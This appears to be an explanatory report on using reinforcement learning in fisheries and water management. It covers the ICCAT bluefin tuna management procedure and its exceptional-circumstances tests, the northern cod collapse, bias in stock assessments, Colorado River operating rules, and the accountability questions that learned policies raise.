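Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). Most never carried out an experiment, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. Walters blamed these failures on a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead a complicated new programme.

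*Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (2013), a review of the scientific literature by Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, identified 1,336 articles, of which 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. These 61 articles described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data.

The two reviews measure different things, so their figures do not give a single success rate. Walters drew on cases that included failed attempts, whereas a literature search can miss abandoned projects and work that agencies publish only in their own reports. Both reviews still suggest that people write about adaptive management far more often than they do it. Chapman and colleagues add that programmes suffer when goals drift, managers leave or institutions change, all of which become more likely over a long experiment.

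### Would reinforcement learning help?

Chapman and colleagues propose using RL where the usual methods force managers to oversimplify. For example, a duck model could include land use and extreme weather, and managers could consider closures that vary by place and date. They suggest training policies on a wide range of simulated environments and using historical data to check and supplement the training. They do not expect RL to easily solve the problem of changing ecosystems.

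The mallard record suggests that the 11 percent bias, the nearly constant harvest rate and the cancelled surveys hindered learning more than limited computing power did. The Service says it cannot yet optimise the rules for all its duck populations together, but its preliminary analyses found that little is lost as a result. An RL policy trained on the original four models would have reflected their bias. Training on models with different amounts of bias might have made the policy more cautious, but somebody would first have had to suspect the problem.

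RL could be more useful for planning probes, because an active manager's state includes the weights on the competing models. In steps of 5 percent, there are 1,771 ways to divide the weight among four models and about 10 million ways to divide it among ten. Each division must be paired with every population size and habitat condition. Dynamic programming can handle the four-model case, but the ten-model case might need deep RL. The natural baseline for RL would be a simple schedule, such as a restrictive season in one flyway every fifth year.

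Even a well-planned probe needs someone to pay for the monitoring and accept the lost harvest, and a better algorithm doesn't change that. Using one may also make the probe harder to defend in public. Chapman and colleagues ask who would be responsible for a bad outcome if the decision came from a policy learned by trial and error. When managers ask hunters or fishers to give up part of this year's harvest, two named models with different predictions are easier to explain than the output of a neural network.

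## The record of management rules in use

Governments have used formal rules or models to set tuna quotas, cod quotas and river releases for years, in some cases decades. None of these cases was an experiment, so a healthy stock is weak evidence that its rule was good. Failures are often easier to trace, because investigators can compare what a model predicted with what happened.

### The bluefin tuna procedure

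The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, chose the BR procedure in November 2022, after the neural-network candidate had dropped out. In Recommendation 22-09, ICCAT (2022) published a calculation that anyone could repeat in a spreadsheet. It works separately for the eastern and western Atlantic:

1. Divide each of five abundance indices by its own average over a period when it was fairly stable.
2. Combine the five in a weighted average.
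3. Average the result over three years, ending two years before the new limit takes effect.
4. Multiply by a harvest factor to get a provisional catch. If the combined index is below 1, reduce the catch further, in proportion to the index.
5. Divide the provisional catch by the current limit and take the square root. A provisional catch 44 percent above the limit becomes a rise of 20 percent.
6. Cap any rise at 20 percent and any fall at 35 percent (10 percent the first time), and ignore changes below 1,000 tonnes in the east or 50 in the west.

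The limit then stands for three years.

The harvest factor changes on a set schedule, rising in the east from 1.235 in 2023 to 2.051 in 2027 and falling in the west from 0.810 to 0.586 by 2030. This schedule seems to explain most of the results of the procedure's second run, in 2025. The recommended catch in the west was 2,568 tonnes, 5.8 percent less than before. The schedule alone lowered the western factor by 12 percent between 2023 and 2026, which becomes a cut of about 6 percent after the square root is taken, so the western index can hardly have changed.

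In the east, the recommended limit rose by 19.3 percent. For the formula to give this result, the combined eastern index must have been about 16 percent lower than in the first run, assuming it stayed above 1. Part of that fall may come from the data. ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, the scientists' 2025 summary, left out the 2023 and 2024 values of the Moroccan and Portuguese trap index because the traps' operations had changed.

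ICCAT's scientists had tested the procedure with this schedule included, although a limit that rises while its index falls looks odd. Anyone can also read the schedule in one line of the recommendation. A neural network that had learned to use the year might behave the same way, but an analyst would have to run special tests to find out.

Catches have stayed close to the limits:

| Year | Eastern limit (tonnes) | Eastern catch (tonnes) | Western limit (tonnes) | Western catch (tonnes) |
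|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the procedure | 36,000 | 35,100 | 2,726 | 2,700 |
| 2023 | 40,570 | 39,244 | 2,726 | 2,564 |
| 2024 | 40,570 | 39,426 | 2,726 | 2,961 |

The eastern stock's condition in 2022 cannot be credited to the procedure. Eastern catches were about 61,000 tonnes in 2007, including 28,000 tonnes that scientists added for unreported fishing. They fell below 10,000 tonnes in 2011, after ICCAT cut quotas and tightened enforcement, and then more than tripled before the procedure existed. The latest full assessments, from 2021 in the west and 2022 in the east, were also done before the procedure began. Scientists began a new status check in 2026, according to ICCAT's *Report of the 2026 First Intersessional Meeting* (2026). The procedure's main objective concerns the stock in year 30, and tuna that hatched in its first year were only three years old in 2026.

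### A yearly test for departure from the simulations

The procedure's safety record comes from simulated oceans, so ICCAT needed a way to notice if the real one stopped resembling them. In Recommendation 23-07, ICCAT (2023) added a protocol for *exceptional circumstances*. Every year the scientists look for four signs:

- A combined index, eastern or western, lies outside the range that contained the middle 95 percent of simulated values for that year.
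- New evidence puts the stock or the fishery in a state that the simulations had not treated as plausible, and this would meaningfully affect the catch advice.
- Three of the ten indices are missing in one year, or two are missing for two years running.
- The catch in either area is at least 20 percent above the limit that the procedure set.

After an alarm, the limit stays in force while the scientists decide whether the advice should change. They then give the Commission options. If the scientists see a decline that calls for action and the Commission cannot agree on what to do, the limit for that area falls by 10 percent the following year.

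The first sign works like a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the real index is one more draw from the simulated futures. If that is true, each index has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, and two independent indices would have a 46 percent chance of at least one in six years. The real figure is probably lower, because an index that is normal one year tends to be normal the next.

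The test is much worse at detecting real problems, because the simulated range covers many different possible oceans. Suppose the simulated values of the index have a standard deviation of 0.4 on a log scale, while the real index varies by only 0.2 around its own average. The alarm sounds when the index falls more than 54 percent below the simulated median. If the real average is 20 percent below that median, the chance of an alarm in any one year is about 0.3 percent. If it is 50 percent below, the chance is only about one in three.

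This insensitivity is partly deliberate. A stock inside the range resembles conditions the procedure has already faced in simulation, and ICCAT doesn't want to reopen negotiations after every bad survey year. But an index can stay inside the range every year while following a path that no simulation produced. Averaging five indices can also hide a rise in one and a fall in another.

A check like this would be harder to design for the neural-network candidate, which had 57 inputs. If each input had its own 95 percent range and the inputs were independent, about 95 percent of years would bring at least one false alarm. Widening each range to 99.9 percent would solve the false-alarm problem but miss more real changes. Even then, the check could miss a combination of individually ordinary values that never appeared together in the network's training data.

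### What happened when new evidence arrived

The first serious test of the protocol was a genetic estimate of the western stock, which ICCAT (2025) reviewed in April 2025. The method, *close-kin mark-recapture*, estimates the number of adult fish from how often scientists find parents and offspring among their samples, since relatives turn up more often in a small population. When scientists refitted the operating models to this estimate, the median estimate of the western stock in 2016 rose from about 70 percent of its target to about 100 percent.

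The scientists could not agree on whether this was an exceptional circumstance. ICCAT (2025) described both positions to its members that November. One side argued that the new estimate did not show a state that the simulations had treated as implausible, and the refitted stock sizes did lie within the range already tested. The other side argued that the estimate changed how scientists should build the models and meaningfully affected the procedure's performance. A ChatGPT-generated overview from ICCAT adds that the combined indices had not prompted the concern, and it lists no exceptional circumstances in 2023 or 2024.

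Both sides had a point, because the protocol tests only whether a state lies inside the simulated range, while the procedure's settings also depend on how much weight each part of that range receives. If the probabilities shift towards one end, the procedure may no longer offer the intended balance between catch and risk, even if every state is still plausible.

The scientists therefore offered two sets of limits, one from the procedure and one from a version retuned to the genetic evidence. The Commission chose neither set as a whole:

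| Limits for 2026–2028 | East (tonnes) | West (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 48,403 | 2,568 | 50,971 |
| Retuned procedure | 45,191 | 2,963 | 48,154 |
| Adopted by the Commission | 48,403 | 3,081.6 | 51,484.6 |

The Commission took the larger of the two figures in the east and set a limit above both in the west. Recommendation 25-05, in which ICCAT (2025) adopted the western limit, states that the procedure gave 2,568 tonnes and that this number should apply unless exceptional circumstances have been confirmed. It also states that a catch of up to 120 percent of the procedure's limit does not trigger the alarm. The Commission set the new limit at exactly 120 percent of the procedure's figure, which made a tolerance meant for overruns part of the quota. As a result, the limit rose by 13 percent instead of falling by the recommended 6 percent.

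The genetic evidence suggests that the western stock is larger than the original models assumed, so the higher limit may be harmless. But the scientists' calculation for a larger western stock included a lower eastern limit, and the two stocks mix. As a safeguard, ICCAT now treats any western catch above 3,081.6 tonnes as an exceptional circumstance.

Countries soon disagreed about that safeguard. In January 2026 the United States told ICCAT that it would keep reporting its recreational catch of western bluefin but would no longer count it against its quota. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026) includes objections from Canada, the European Union and Japan. Canada argued that the simulations assumed the limit covers all fishing deaths, so leaving some out would invalidate the test results. Japan put the American recreational catch in 2024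 at 451 tonnes. If the western fleets caught the whole quota and anglers took another 451 tonnes, the total would be 38 percent above what the procedure recommended.

Southern bluefin tuna, which another commission (CCSBT) manages with its own tested procedure, presented the opposite problem, an index that looked too high. Takahashi and Itoh (2025) found that all three inputs to that procedure were within their simulated ranges. In 2026, the scientists declared exceptional circumstances because Japanese longline boats had reported a very high catch rate for 2025. According to CCSBT, they judged the risk to the stock to be low and kept their advice of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029, which the commission adopted. The latest assessment puts the stock at 28 percent of its original breeding capacity, up from 23 percent in 2023. This gives the decision some support, although the uncertainty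 ranges of the two estimates overlap heavily.

### Northern cod

Misleadingly high catch rates helped destroy the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. Foreign trawlers had depleted the cod before Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977. Canadian managers then chose a cautious fishing rate, which would have removed less than a fifth of the catchable fish each year. To turn that rate into tonnes, they needed an estimate of the stock, which scientists reconstructed from past catches and calibrated with a research survey and the catch rates of commercial trawlers.

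The trawlers kept catching cod quickly while the stock shrank, because cod gather in dense groups and skippers were getting better at finding them. Scientists use the term *hyperstability* when the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock. For example, if the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the stock, a stock that has lost three-quarters of its fish still gives half the old catch rate.

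By 1989 the scientists had concluded that the stock was much smaller than they had thought, and that the fleet had been fishing at least twice as hard as intended. Overestimating the stock by a factor of two is enough to explain this. If natural deaths and the target fishing rate are both 0.2 a year, the quota should take about 16 percent of the fish. With half as many fish, the same quota takes 33 percent, and the fishing rate rises to about 0.45.

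The scientists' target rate implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government set 235,000 to protect jobs. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost work. The model's error explains why the danger went unnoticed for much of the 1980s, but not why the quota stayed so high for three years after scientists had recognized the danger.

The water was also unusually cold around 1990, and capelin, the cod's main prey, collapsed in 1991. In a 1994 analysis, the biologists Hutchings and Myers blamed the cod's collapse on overfishing, not the cold. Later researchers gave more weight to the lack of capelin, especially in explaining why the cod recovered so slowly. The fishery was originally closed for two years but stayed closed for 32.

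The reopening also depended on a model. In 2023 Canadian scientists extended their assessment further into the past and lowered the stock-size threshold for the critical zone. The stock moved out of that zone because of the new calculation, not because the number of fish had suddenly increased. The government ended the moratorium in June 2024 and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes.

### Comparing old assessments with later ones

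*Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) examines how common such overestimates are. For 230 fisheries, it compares the stock size that scientists estimated at the time with the estimate for the same year in a later assessment. The later assessment has more data because it includes catches of fish that were too young to be counted the first time.

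The earlier estimates were generally too high for stocks that were overfished, of low commercial value or in warming waters. Many apparent recoveries of overfished stocks disappeared when scientists reassessed the stocks. After correcting for this bias, Edgar and colleagues estimated that the number of stocks below a tenth of their largest historical size was probably 85 percent higher than the official figures showed. In a commentary published alongside the study, the fisheries scientists Rainer Froese and Daniel Pauly called for simpler models and more caution when estimates are uncertain.

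The comparison could still understate the true errors. If both assessments assume too low a natural death rate, for example, comparing them will not reveal that error.

Sorting stocks by estimated size can also create an apparent bias. Suppose that early and late estimates are both unbiased, each with an independent error of 0.2 on a log scale, and that true stock sizes vary by 0.4. If an analyst picks the quarter of stocks with the lowest late estimates, some will be there only because their late estimate was too low. The early estimates for that group will then look about 12 percent too high, even though they are unbiased. This could inflate the result for overfished stocks if the analyst classifies them by the later assessment. It would not explain a link with warming, because water temperature does not depend on the estimate.

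The study matters for RL because analysts usually fit fishery simulators to the same data, using similar models. If depleted stocks look larger than they are, a simulator is likely to be too optimistic where caution matters most. Procedures such as BR avoid part of the problem by responding to changes in an index instead of an estimate of total stock, but they would still respond wrongly if the index were a hyperstable catch rate.

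### A river with less water than its rules expected

Managers on the Colorado River had accurate measurements of the water they held but misjudged the range of future flows. The seven states divided the river in 1922, after an unusually wet period. Their agreement and a later treaty with Mexico promised a total of 16.5 million acre-feet a year. The river's natural flow averaged about 15 million acre-feet a year in the twentieth century and has averaged about 12.4 million since 2000.

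The 2007 operating rules linked releases from Lake Powell to the levels of Lake Powell and Lake Mead, and reduced deliveries to Arizona and Nevada when Mead fell below set levels. These rules are a feedback policy, much like a harvest control rule. To test them, the Bureau of Reclamation mainly replayed the flows of 1906 to 2005, starting each simulation in a different year. This method changed when past droughts occurred in the simulations, but it could not represent a drier climate.

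The low flow after 2000 was unlikely by the standards of that record. If yearly flows are independent and average 15 million acre-feet, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 million, the probability of a 20-year average as low as 12.4 million is about 1 in 290. If dry years tend to follow dry years, with a correlation of 0.25, the probability rises to about 1 in 55. An alarm like ICCAT's would have sounded only after many years of low flow.

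The rules responded as storage fell, but not strongly enough. Flow had dropped by 2.6 million acre-feet a year, and the largest cut the rules imposed on Arizona and Nevada was 500,000, about a fifth of that. An RL policy with the same permitted cuts would have faced the same limit. The states agreed on further cuts in 2019, and the first official shortage came in 2022, but by then the reservoirs had lost most of their reserve. The federal government replaced the 2007 rules with two-year guidelines in August 2026, after both reservoirs had hit record lows.

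Climate was only one cause of Lake Mead's decline. Even with normal releases from Powell, downstream use and evaporation took more water from the lake each year than flowed in. Udall and Overpeck (2017) attributed about a third of the fall in the Colorado River's flow between 2000 and 2014 to higher temperatures, with a plausible range from a sixth to a half, and most of the rest to low precipitation. The uncertainty about temperature's share matters for the next set of rules because precipitation may return to its old average, but the extra evaporation caused by warming probably won't.

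### Has any agency used a policy trained by reinforcement learning?

No fisheries, forestry or water agency appears to have used an RL-trained policy to set a catch limit, choose trees to fell or release water, either in a formal pilot or in routine control. Such policies also seem to have no documented use in official advice. Private hydropower and timber companies publish less about their software, so there is little public evidence about whether they use RL.

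The neural network for Atlantic bluefin probably came closest to official use in fisheries, but it learned from labelled examples and never set a quota. The walleye policies came from a collaboration that included people close to management, but they were tested only in simulation.

Brazil's electricity operator has planned hydropower for more than two decades with stochastic dual dynamic programming, a method closer to reinforcement learning. Like an RL policy, the method depends on simulated inflows and a numerical objective. In 2013 the government changed that objective to give extra weight to the driest scenarios. During a severe drought in 2021, it set up an emergency committee with power to override normal limits on reservoirs and river flows. Brazil's experience shows that a government can run a large water system on computed values of stored water for decades, but also that officials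 step in when the results become politically or physically dangerous.

### Who sets the reward, and who answers for the result?

Designing a reward function means choosing whose interests count, and by how much. Ordinary management procedures involve the same choice, and part of it is made openly, as when ICCAT's member governments agreed how much risk to the bluefin stocks they would accept. Other parts are recorded as numbers in a technical annex. In the west, the developers tripled the weights of three of the five indices to avoid a steep drop in the median catch limit during the 2030s, which was a decision about who would bear a cut and when. The change appears to have raised those three indices' share of the combined index from about half to more than three-quarters.

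An RL developer makes many more choices of this kind, including the discount factor, the penalty for a closure and the range of simulators. Each choice can move income between fleets or generations. The people who supply the data and write the simulator also gain influence over the policy, and small-scale fishers are less likely to be among them than governments or large companies. Before training starts, the agency could publish the reward in ordinary units, such as the tonnes of catch it would give up to lower the risk of collapse by one percentage point. Fishers could then argue about that number without understanding the network.

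Responsibility is harder to assign when an outcome takes decades to appear. If the western bluefin stock declines in the 2040s, the cause could be the procedure, the extra 20 percent, uncounted recreational catches or warmer water. The record will at least show that the procedure recommended 2,568 tonnes and that governments chose 3,081.6. A published neural rule would leave the same kind of record, but officials could more easily reject an unwelcome number by saying nobody understood it, or accept a convenient one and later blame the algorithm.

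The law already requires reasons for many of these decisions. In the United States, a court can overturn a regulation if the agency does not show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. In 2000 a federal appeals court rejected the 1999 quota for summer flounder because it had at most an 18 percent chance of meeting the agency's target for the fishing rate, and the court required at least a 50 percent chance. The court could compare the quota with the agency's stated goal without understanding every equation in the stock model.

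A neural rule could probably satisfy part of such a duty. The agency could publish the network and its inputs so that anyone could reproduce the limit, and explain that it chose the rule for its results in simulation. The agency would have more trouble explaining why this year's limit fell after a survey rose, which could happen with the bluefin network. Software can estimate how much each input contributed to the limit, but that does not show that the network responded for a good biological reason.

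The European Union's AI Act classes AI safety components in water supply as high-risk and requires documentation and human oversight for them. However, the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not cover that category, and its list of high-risk uses does not mention catch limits or felling plans. For most learned policies in fisheries, forestry and water management, the duty to explain would therefore come from ordinary administrative, fisheries and environmental law, and it would fall on the agency that adopted the rule.
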